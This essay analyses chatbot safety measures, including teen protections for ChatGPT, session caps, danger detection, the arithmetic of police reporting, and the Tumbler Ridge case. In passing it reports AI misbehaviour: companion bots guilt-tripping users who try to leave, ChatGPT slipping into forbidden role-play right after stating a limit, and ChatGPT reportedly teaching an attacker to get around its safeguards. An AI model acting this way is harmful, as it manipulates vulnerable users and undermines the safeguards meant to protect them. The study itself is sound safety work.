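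(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.74/n

With 3,000 conversations, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.16%, so the assistant doesn't pass. To pass it, the company would need about 4,750 conversations with no more than one failure.

A release threshold is only effective if someone can enforce it, so one named person should have the authority to refuse release, and that person's pay should not depend on user growth. A panel that only advises can't fill this role. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) describes a council of experts on youth development, mental health and human-computer interaction who advise on products and policy, while OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make." That rightly keeps responsibility with the company but leaves unclear who inside it can refuse a release. The person who decides should also record the reasons.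 At OpenAI, such a record would have shown why the safety researchers' idea of break reminders made no progress for months.

If the assistant meets every threshold, the company can release it to everyone. If it falls short only for some users or uses, a restricted release makes sense, provided the company has confirmed by testing that it can exclude those users or uses. Otherwise the company should delay the release.

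### A published pass mark: the rating of ChatGPT for Teens

No developer appears to have published the score at which it would hold back an assistant for these harms. The clearest public example of a pass mark is in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), from the Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute is an outside evaluator and part of Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group that rates technology for families. It has five "Red Lines", severe harms such as self-harm and disordered eating, and expects an assistant to point the user to help in at least 95% of the cases that call for it. An assistant that misses this mark on any Red Line gets the lowest child safety rating, however well it does elsewhere.

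OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. It is a collection of settings, classifiers and interface features that the company turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17. The institute had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, and it ran the same prompts again from August 25 to September 28, more than 4,000 in all. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 different mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers recorded what the replies to those 201 offered:

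| The reply mentioned | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| A trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT generally did not give instructions for self-harm or disordered eating, and it refused all romantic and sexual role-play. But it scored below 95% on three of the five Red Lines, and on October 7 Common Sense Media rated it an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The group urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests confirm that the protections work.

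The evidence that ChatGPT falls short of the 95% mark is firmer than the evidence that it got worse. The drop from 77% to 74% is about six prompts, which could be chance, while 74% is far below 95%. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so even the larger fall in hotline referrals might have nothing to do with the teen settings. It also did not calculate how well its scorers agreed with each other. The standard for passing is also a matter of judgment, since a reply that urges a teenager to tell a parent but mentions no hotline or professional counts as a miss. A company that tried too hard to meet that standard could end up referring everyone. ChatGPT already offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder, none of which needed one.

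The most disputed finding is that parents received no alerts when testers posed as teenagers in crisis. The testers used more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's, for between five minutes and an hour. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The institute responded that it had linked some of the accounts for longer than the three hours OpenAI specified. OpenAI's objection is a good one for the newer accounts, but it doesn't explain why the others produced no alerts.

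OpenAI also told Fried that its own, larger data showed more hotline resources appearing to users under 18 over the period. Both sides could be right, because the number of hotline messages across all of ChatGPT rises if more teenagers use it or more of them mention a crisis, whereas the institute measured how often hotlines appeared in replies to a fixed set of prompts. Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). This conflict of interest would normally favor a lenient rating, so it is unlikely to explain the harsh rating.

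The launch also shows why a company should test a restriction before relying on it. OpenAI announced eating disorder alerts on August 18 but did not start them until September 10, and some features arrived more than four weeks after the announcement. Teenagers were already using ChatGPT, so delaying the features that were ready would have helped nobody, but parents could not tell which protections were working.

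### Caps on conversation length

The bluntest limit ends the conversation after a fixed number of turns. Microsoft introduced one in February 2023 for the new Bing, a search engine with a built-in assistant, after early users found that its replies could become rude or go off topic in long chats. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* said that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model" and announced a cap of five turns per session and 50 per day. When users reached the session cap, they had to start a new topic, which cleared the context. Microsoft expected little disruption because the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

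Users objected on social media, and Microsoft began relaxing the limits within days. It raised the cap to six turns per session and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, and then added a counter showing users how close they were to the limit. Meanwhile, its engineers worked on the cause. According to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*, the model had sometimes failed to distinguish its own answers from search results and users' questions, and a tagging system helped it tell them apart. Microsoft raised the cap to 20 turns, and by June 2023 to 30 per conversation and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. In April 2024 it removed both limits for business customers of Copilot for Microsoft 365.

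Microsoft used the cap as a stopgap while it repaired the model, which is probably the best use for one. The company doesn't seem to have published figures on how often Bing misbehaved before and after the cap, so the episode is weak evidence that caps work.

How much a cap on conversation length can help depends on whether the risk per reply rises as the conversation goes on. The heavy user in the earlier example receives 200 replies. If every reply carries the same independent risk of 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure is 18%, and splitting the replies into 40 chats of five doesn't change it. But if the risk climbs from 0.1% to 1% over one long chat and drops back whenever a new one starts, the same split reduces that chance from 67% to about 20%. The experiments suggest that real assistants are closer to the second case. They also suggest that even five turns can be too many, since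 scores in Liu and colleagues' medical test fell sharply within three.

Users can also continue a harmful conversation in a new chat, as one participant did by repeatedly pasting in a text to preserve the chatbot's personality. A cap on chat length also cuts off a student halfway through an essay, not just a user in a delusional conversation. Someone in crisis may take the cutoff as a rejection, so the last reply before the cap has to direct them to a person or service that can help.

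### Break reminders

In long sessions, ChatGPT shows a pop-up that suggests a break but leaves the decision to the user. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights organization, criticizes the pop-up's design. The "keep chatting" button is large and black, while the option to leave is small text reading "This was helpful", which doesn't make clear that it leads out of the conversation.

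Teenagers may rarely see the reminder. In nearly 2,000 prompts on ChatGPT for Teens, the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers saw it twice, both times in conversations of more than 150 messages. It never appeared in three-hour sessions of close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. The length of a single chat seems to trigger the reminder, so a teenager who opens a new chat every half hour can spend a whole evening on ChatGPT without seeing it. Counting total time across chats would be an easy fix.

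Reminders cost little and take nothing away from users, which explains why they are popular with companies and with the legislators who now require them. There is little evidence that they change behavior. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, includes features that encourage breaks in a list of options for Congress, but notes that much of what is known about these interactions comes from short-term studies or company disclosures. A company that relies on reminders should at least measure how many users stop after seeing one.

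### Routing sensitive conversations to another model

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI said its tests showed that these models follow safety guidelines more consistently and resist manipulation better.

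Routing can only help in the conversations that the system recognizes as sensitive. If the ordinary model fails in a share f₁ of sensitive conversations, the safer model in a share f₂, and the system recognizes a share d of them, the overall failure rate is:

f = d · f₂ + (1 − d) · f₁

With f₁ = 10%, f₂ = 2% and d = 70%, the rate falls from 10% to 4.4%. More than two-thirds of the remaining failures are in conversations the system never recognized, so improving detection would now help more than improving the safer model. The real rate may be higher than 4.4%, because the conversations hardest to recognize are probably also the hardest to answer well.

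The safer model also receives the earlier conversation. If the first model has spent 40 turns encouraging a delusion, the second continues a conversation in which the assistant has already agreed with it. Testers should therefore measure f₂ on conversations taken over midway, and a company might do better to route early, on weak signs of danger. However, reasoning models are slower and more expensive to run, and some users will resent losing the model they picked.

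### Limits on memory and role-play

Many assistants carry information from one chat to the next. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists memory and human-like personality among the design features linked to harm in young users. OpenAI lets parents turn off memory on a linked teenager's account. With memory off, a persona or false belief from an earlier chat doesn't carry over to a new one by itself.

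But the same history can contain warning signs. OpenAI's safety summaries depend on carrying them forward, and the few parental alerts that the Youth AI Safety Institute received all came from accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects. In one of its tests, a supposed 13-year-old described symptoms of psychosis, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget everything. ChatGPT said that it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult. A company can avoid this conflict by storing safety notes separately from the memory that shapes the assistant's personality, so that clearing the memory leaves the notes in place. This gives users less privacy, because the company will still have a record of what they believe they erased.

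Some companies have the model summarize the older parts of a long chat to make room for more. A researcher quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense* warns that odd behavior from earlier in the chat could end up in the summary and remain there after the messages that produced it are gone.

Research supports limits on role-play more strongly than limits on memory. Lu and colleagues found that some of the personas farthest from the trained assistant gave many more harmful answers. But limits on role-play are hard to enforce. OpenAI's rules for users under 18 forbid first-person violent role-play even when it isn't graphic. When testers asked for such scenes, ChatGPT stated a limit and then began to play the part in the next sentence. It rejected open declarations of romance but played the partner of a jealous user when the question only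 implied a relationship. Filters that look for forbidden words will miss cases like this, and stricter ones would also block a drama student rehearsing a scene. Joshi and colleagues propose keeping role-play and simulated emotion off until the user switches them on, which leaves both available to people who want them.

### Age checks and parental controls

A company that wants to treat minors differently has to know which users are minors. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), from the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, distinguishes three ways to determine age. With attestation, the user types in a birth date. Estimation infers age from behavior, and verification requires proof such as a driver's license. Attestation is easy to cheat, and verification makes users hand over sensitive documents, so large platforms have turned to estimation and ask for proof mainly when a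 user disputes the result.

Since January 2026, OpenAI has estimated users' ages from signals such as account age, hours of use and the subjects discussed. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then posed as young adolescents for seven days, sending about 1,000 prompts. They said they were 13, and ChatGPT acknowledged it, but the teen protections never came on. OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately waits for several signals and may need up to two weeks, during which users get some added protection. The test was too short to show that this process fails, but it does show that a child who says they are 13 can go a week without the full protections. OpenAI could apply them provisionally while it waits for more signals.

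The opposite error is to class an adult as a minor. OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. If 900 million of them were adults and the system wrongly classed 2% of those as minors, 18 million adults would have to prove their age to an outside company or accept the teenage version. Koh (2026), in *mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors*, supports requiring such checks by law. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, prefers controls that parents set themselves, such as time limits, privacy settings and content filters, in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026).

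The privacy objection to age checks is serious when a company demands documents from everyone, but much weaker when it estimates users' ages and asks for documents only from those who want to leave the teenage version. Even then, the company should delete the documents after the check. It can further reduce the need for checks by giving everyone the protections that adults would hardly miss.

Parental controls avoid most of the privacy problem but depend on the parents. On ChatGPT, a parent can link to a teenager's account, set Quiet Hours when the app shuts down, and receive alerts. The teenager has to agree to the link and can end it at any time. Quiet Hours followed the clock on the teenager's device, so changing the device's time zone defeated them. Teenagers could also leave the tutoring mode during the Study Hours a parent had set. OpenAI said it had intended this flexibility after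 consulting teenagers and education experts. That choice is defensible for homework, but it would surprise a parent who expected the 	setting to be enforced. Fixing these weaknesses would still not help every family. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, published before the institute's tests, warned that such controls had done little for most families on social media, where many people found them confusing or never turned them on.

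### Excluding a use or an age group

A company can also rule out a use entirely, and therapy is the usual candidate. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) concluded that general assistants cannot safely handle the full range of teenagers' mental health conditions, even though they have improved at handling explicit talk of suicide. The Consumer Federation of America (January 2026) reported on tests of five therapy chatbots. All five falsely told users that their conversations were confidential, and a few encouraged a user's wish to stop taking medication. The American Psychological Association advises parents not to treat general-purpose chatbots as a substitute for professional care, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

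Writing "not for therapy" in the terms of use changes very little. JCOTS cites a survey in which 14% of American adults said they use chatbots for companionship or emotional support, and it concludes that policy can't meaningfully distinguish companion chatbots from general ones used for company. An exclusion has to govern what the assistant does. The assistant can refuse to pose as a therapist or advise on medication while still listening and helping the person find care. In the institute's tests, ChatGPT often failed at this last step, recommending a doctor and then offering to do part of the doctor's job itself.

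Character.AI went further and barred users under 18 from its main product, open-ended chat with invented characters. Several lawsuits had accused the company of endangering children. It announced the ban on October 29, 2025, to take effect by November 25 (Nolan, 2025). During the transition, described in Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*, teenagers were first limited to two hours of chat a day, and the company lowered that limit over the following weeks. They could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. To identify minors, Character.AI combined its own age-estimation model with outside tools such as Persona. The American Bazaar quotes the company as calling the ban "the right thing to do", given the questions about how teenagers should interact with the technology.

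No published study appears to have measured whether those teenagers became safer or where they went. The restriction also did nothing for adults, who JCOTS found had suffered documented harms as well. Straight Arrow News describes an investigation by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found that Character.AI assisted users planning violence 83.3% of the time. The company's head of safety engineering responded that the under-18 service has no open-ended conversations.

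Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 to sell itself under court supervision. In its notice, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Straight Arrow News cites reporting that safety changes had made the characters less compelling and that users were leaving. Nothing published separates the effect of restricting minors from the cost of the expensive lawsuits that led to the restriction, though competitors may still conclude that such restrictions ruin a companion business.

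### People who benefit, and people who leave

Strict limits can deprive users of benefits. The Digital Wellness Lab's *Recommendations for Industry* draws on a survey of nearly 3,000 teenagers in the United States, Brazil and France. Learning was their main use of chatbots in all three countries, and most said the tools helped them understand material more deeply. This argues strongly against keeping teenagers off ChatGPT altogether, as Common Sense Media wants for now, but only weakly against Character.AI's restriction, because teenagers don't need an open-ended relationship with an invented character to learn. The evidence on lonely people is mixed. Joshi and colleagues cite studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness and one in which extensive use increased it, which favors limiting heavy use over banning all use.

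Teenagers may also move to worse products. Americans for Responsible Innovation infers this from the popularity of companion apps that allow romantic or sexual role-play. Straight Arrow News adds that AI coding tools have made it easy to launch chatbots with few safeguards, and that many of these chatbots are built on open-weight models.

How much this matters depends on the numbers. Suppose a restriction removes all the risk on the original platform, r₁ per user, and a share s of the excluded users move to an app with the higher risk r₂. The restriction still reduces total harm as long as:

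s · r₂ < r₁

If the other app is three times as dangerous, the restriction helps unless more than a third of users switch. Nobody seems to have measured what share of Character.AI's former teenage users switched (s) or how risky their new apps are (r₂). Until someone does, the possibility of switching is a reason to prefer mild limits that few users would leave over, and to apply the same rules to all platforms. It doesn't justify removing limits altogether, since by that reasoning the least careful company would set the standard for everyone.

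### The incentive to prolong a conversation

Companies that warn about the drawbacks of limits often have a financial interest in long conversations. Joshi and colleagues catalog 37 "dark patterns", design choices that deceive or manipulate users, several of which keep people talking. ChatGPT and Claude frequently end a reply with a follow-up question or a suggestion, and ChatGPT has used teasers about what it could reveal next. Replika rewards users for logging in on consecutive days. The researchers compiled their list from studies of other technologies and then looked for examples in chatbots, so it shows which forms the problem can take but not how common they are.

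They also cite experiments with firmer numbers. In a study by De Freitas and colleagues, companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI answered 37% of users' attempts to leave with appeals to guilt or to the fear of missing out. These tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Joshi and colleagues allow that companies may not have planned this, since a model can pick up this behavior from its training. But the differences between platforms suggest that design choices matter, and in at least one case the intention is documented. Leaked Meta documents quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation describe training chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention."

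The financial incentive to prolong use varies by business model. A platform that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computation behind every extra reply, so its heaviest users may cost more than they bring in. A companion app that sells upgrades to attached users, or a service that sells advertising, profits more directly from time spent. JCOTS cautions that there is still little evidence that particular design features cause harm across the population. Even so, the financial incentive is a good reason not to let a team whose success depends on usage set the limits.

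Removing the hooks that keep users chatting takes some care, because safety questions can be lost in the process. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, almost all of ChatGPT's replies to the institute's crisis prompts contained a question, and 28% ended with one. Afterward, only 13% contained a question and 2% ended with one. Many of the lost questions had been safety checks, such as whether the teenager felt faint or had chest pain, while the offers to keep chatting remained.

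## Detecting danger in live conversations and deciding when to act

Age limits and session caps apply to whole groups of users, most of whom are in no danger. The company running an assistant also has to find the few conversations that are turning dangerous and decide how to respond to each one. Its options range from making the next reply more cautious to calling the police.

### Risk that builds up over many messages

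A filter that scores one message at a time has no way to use what came before. A question about someone's daily routine is harmless from a person planning a surprise party, but alarming from one who wrote an hour earlier about wanting revenge. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how weak signs add up:

odds after n messages = starting odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

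Each L is how many times more likely someone planning violence is to send a given message than anyone else is. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 involves a real threat, and a user sends six messages that each have an L of 5. One such message raises the probability of a real threat to about 0.005%, far too low to act on. All six together raise it to about 13.5%. The formula treats the messages as independent evidence, which overstates the probability, because a crime novelist might well send all six. A good detector therefore also has to weigh innocent explanations.

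The simplest detector for whole conversations keeps a running total of the scores for single messages. A more capable one has a language model judge the entire exchange, which can reveal a plan spread over harmless-looking questions. If the model rereads everything after each turn, however, a conversation of 200 turns requires it to process 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 turns instead of 200. Engineers can reduce this work by checking only every tenth turn or by carrying forward a short summary, but then the detector may react late or lose an important detail. The detector should also read the assistant's replies. In Salmani and Lewis's simulated conversations, the user's messages became milder while the replies kept getting worse, so a detector that read only the user's messages would have rated the conversations as improving.

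OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a combination of classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and hash matching, which compares content with known harmful material. These systems analyze a user's behavior as well as the text. Trained staff then review flagged messages in the context of the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time.

Relying on history can also cause a detector to miss a sudden crisis. ChatGPT's parental alerts may have this weakness. The Youth AI Safety Institute, in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, inferred from its tests that the alerts depend on accumulated history and not on the severity of what a teenager writes. OpenAI disputes part of the testing, but any detector that relies on history carries this risk. A company needs one detector for explicit statements and another for gradual change, and each should be able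 to raise an alarm on its own.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI's safety summaries are notes that carry warning signs of suicide risk, self-harm and intent to harm others from one chat into later ones. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and they are separate from the memory that personalizes its replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note and how long the model should consider it. OpenAI says that it keeps the notes "only for a limited time" but does not specify how long or explain whether users can read or correct them.

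OpenAI tested the May updates on staged high-risk conversations and reported these improvements in safe responses:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations | 39% | 52% |

The figures for several conversations come from GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI does not state whether any of the four percentages is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. If, for example, the model had answered safely in 40% of the harm-to-others cases before, a relative gain of 52% would bring it to about 61%, while a gain of 52 points would bring it to 92%.

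The results also don't show how much the summaries contributed, because OpenAI at the same time trained ChatGPT to use context more carefully. Testing the same model with and without the summaries would measure their effect.

Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score deserves more attention than OpenAI gave it, because an average of 4.34 could mean that most notes contain a trivial slip, or that about one in six scored 1 and the rest scored 5. A note that records a novelist's plot as a plan could make ChatGPT treat the novelist as a possible danger in every chat until the note expires. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with the notes and without them, so the harm to ordinary users is probably small.

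### The ladder of responses

OpenAI has published the fullest account of what it does after it detects danger. It described most of the steps in April 2026 and on October 30 added more, which were due to roll out over the following weeks. The later steps include ending chats automatically and pausing accounts (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026), and giving more cautious answers after warning signs in recent chats (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026).

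| Response | OpenAI's published threshold |
|---|---|
| More cautious reply | Warning signs of possible violence in recent chats |
| Crisis resources | Distress or a risk of self-harm; in the most serious cases, advice to seek emergency help |
| Alert to a parent | Possible signs of acute distress in a linked teenager's chats, found by the system and human reviewers; since July 2026, also the loss of the teenager's account over violence |
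| Alert to a trusted contact | An adult user "may need additional support" |
| Human review | A flag from an automated system |
| End of the chat | Signs that the user is fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone |
| Temporary pause of the account | Several chats ended for that reason |
| Ban | A finding that the user committed a "bannable offense" |
| Report to police | An "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |

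All these thresholds are stated in words rather than numbers. "Imminent" could mean tonight or this month, so two careful reviewers could apply it differently to the same chat. OpenAI has not published any measure of how often its reviewers agree.

The mildest responses need the least evidence because a mistake does little harm. Under one of the October changes, ChatGPT will give every user less detail about past mass attacks. This requires no detection or guessing about intent, but historians and reporters lose information too.

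Telling a third person is a bigger step. A parent who receives an alert sees only the information needed to keep the teenager safe, not the conversation itself. OpenAI announced in April that adult users would be able to name a trusted contact in advance. This is good for privacy because the user chooses the person and consents while well. It will do less for people who have nobody to name, and it could do harm if the contact is a controlling partner. The announcement also gives the vaguest threshold for acting.

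OpenAI may report threats to others to the police after human review, according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. But it does not report self-harm, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account of a Florida case. The two risks can overlap, as in that case, where OpenAI reported a man who had written about killing his former girlfriend and then himself.

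Other companies have published less. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counts two reports to police by Anthropic within six weeks and finds no published threshold for either. Brinsa is a consultant writing on a personal blog, so the count may be incomplete.

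### Why most alerts are false

The false alarms that distort test scores are a bigger problem in live monitoring, because real threats are so rare. Suppose a service has 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 contain a real threat. Its detector catches 90% of the real threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations:

true alerts = 0.9 × 1,000 = 900

false alerts = 0.001 × 99,999,000 ≈ 100,000

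share of alerts that are real = 900 / 100,900 ≈ 0.9%

Only about one alert in 112 identifies a real threat, and the detector misses 100 other threats. ChatGPT would handle 100 million conversations in less than a day even if each user had only one a week. If a reviewer needs five minutes per alert, the alerts from 100 million conversations take about 8,400 hours to review, or a day's work for 1,400 people reading for six hours each. A company that won't hire that many people has to rank the alerts and read the most urgent first, or make the detector less sensitive and miss more threats.

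Human review greatly reduces the number of false alarms but doesn't solve the problem. If reviewers recognize 90% of the real threats and pass on only 1% of the false alarms, the police receive 810 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. For nine in ten reports to be right, reviewers could pass on no more than about one false alarm in 1,100, which is hard to achieve when they are reading text from strangers.

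How certain a company should be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a threat is real, H the harm that a police report would on average prevent if it is, and W the harm done by reporting an innocent person. Reporting does more good than harm when:

p · H > (1 − p) · W, so p > W / (W + H)

If H is 100 times W, the company should report to the police at any probability above about 1%. Only 0.9% of the raw alerts in the example are real, which is just short of that threshold even on such a generous assumption. An automated system should therefore never report anyone by itself. For a more cautious reply, W is close to zero, so a 0.9% probability is more than enough to justify it.

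OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, a little over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. A total this small shows that OpenAI does not pass on every alert. It could reflect careful reviewers and few real threats, or a threshold so strict that most real threats never reach the police. No one can tell which unless OpenAI publishes the outcomes, including any later violence by users it chose not to report.

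### Tumbler Ridge

According to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*, an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting on February 10, 2026, in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She killed eight people and then herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports about 25 people injured, and The Standard reports 27.

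OpenAI detected the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, according to a letter from its vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system found the account, and human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning." It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, as the force confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

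She had opened a second account after the ban. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but the company discovered the account only after her name became public.

O'Leary's letter leaves out how contested the decision was. About a dozen employees debated whether to act, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by The Standard. British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in September, alleges that the review team recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, but no court has tested that claim.

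The province also argues that one telephone call could have prevented the shooting. Nobody can know this, because eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and it is unclear what the police would have found or been allowed to do in June 2025. The base-rate problem explains why a company can't report every automated alert, but it is a weaker defense in this case, which human reviewers had already examined and several of them had found worrying. The probability of a real threat must have looked much higher than 0.9%.

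Much depends on what the chats contained, but OpenAI refused to give them to the province. Later in September, an American journalist published some of them. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) relays the journalist's finding that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its own safeguards. If that is right, ChatGPT contributed to the misuse, and OpenAI's reviewers needed to examine its replies as closely as the attacker's messages.

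OpenAI has since dropped its requirement that a user mention the target, means and timing of an attack before the company sees an imminent risk. Mental health and behavioral experts also help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under these rules OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today. OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, crisis resources suited to the user's region, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of its automated thresholds.

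It is unclear whether OpenAI changed its criteria before the shooting. O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months" before the letter, which would put it before the shooting, but when Global News asked when the new rules took effect, it got no answer. If OpenAI had loosened its criteria by the end of 2025, it could have applied them to recently banned accounts, including this one, which the company says would have qualified. O'Leary did not mention any such review. In March, Solomon asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the RCMP, as Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Any company that lowers its threshold should reassess past cases without being asked, at least those its reviewers had found difficult.

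Canadian officials also want to stop leaving the decision to companies. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, points out that limiting who may use chatbots doesn't settle what a company must do when it detects alarming behavior by a user of any age. Talks between Solomon and OpenAI reportedly covered a way for Canadian experts to assess flagged chats. A federal bill introduced in June, C-34, would require protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general has also asked for a change to the Criminal Code, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

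### The San Francisco stalking order

In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT had fueled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. The complaint alleges that he used it to write false clinical reports portraying her as dangerous, and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues.

On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until May 6, when the court would consider a longer order. He also ordered the company to give the woman's lawyers copies of the man's chat logs by April 17. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already suspended the account on April 8, a day before she sued. The suspension order therefore only kept in place a step the company had already taken, and it did not decide who was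 to blame.

More troublingly, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged the man in August 2025 under the label "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated his account, and that a human reviewer restored it the next day even though the chats named people he was targeting. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included communicating bomb threats. If the allegation is true, a human review meant to correct false alarms overrode a correct warning. A company can guard against this by requiring a second reviewer before it restores an account flagged for violence.

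The woman also says she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse and that it failed to act. The company says it first learned of the situation on April 8. A report from a named victim is much stronger evidence than an automated flag, because she knows things about the user that aren't in the chat logs. Her report should go straight to a reviewer who can see the account's earlier flags.

These two cases are weak evidence of how often OpenAI's reviewers make mistakes, because lawsuits make failures public, while threats the company dealt with quietly rarely become known. In both cases, however, the automated system had reportedly worked.

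### Privacy, wrongful reports and people who stay silent

The case for reporting is strongest when the likely victim has no other way of learning about the danger. The Florida man, a 25-year-old financial analyst, told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and confirmed in some chats that she didn't know about the threats. OpenAI's reviewers reported him, and the FBI passed the logs to the county sheriff. Before arresting him, detectives compared the logs with text messages he had sent her, so they weren't relying on the chats alone. Huxiu reports that he pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation, under terms that bar him from contacting her or having guns.

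A Brazilian case is less clear. OpenAI reported a 36-year-old farmer whom the authorities accuse of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies, according to press reports summarized by Rijo. OpenAI linked to this case as evidence that its reports disrupt violent plans. Half a conversation is poor evidence, because a violent sentence may answer a question the assistant asked or continue a story it began. A company that reports someone should send both sides.

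A mistaken report to the police can do damage even if it leads to no charges. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by the law firm Edelson, relays OpenAI's argument that too many reports could distress young people if officers turn up unannounced. Edelson represents the woman in the stalking case and is critical of the company, but the concern is fair. OpenAI lets users appeal a ban, but its published policy describes no way to contest a report to the police.

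Geist (2026) argues more broadly in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that holding companies liable for failing to report private conversations undermines privacy and encourages them to watch their users more closely. OpenAI already scans chats and has staff read some of them, so a decision not to report a threat it has found protects little privacy. Geist's argument is stronger against a legal duty to report. If a company faces heavy damages for a missed threat and none for a wrongful report, it will read more chats and report more people. Huxiu notes that American law already allows a company to disclose chats voluntarily in an emergency but sets no specific safety standard for doing so. Plaintiffs suing over a shooting at Florida State University argue that OpenAI had a duty to warn. A law that creates such a duty should limit it to serious threats that a person has reviewed, and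 protect users against careless reports.

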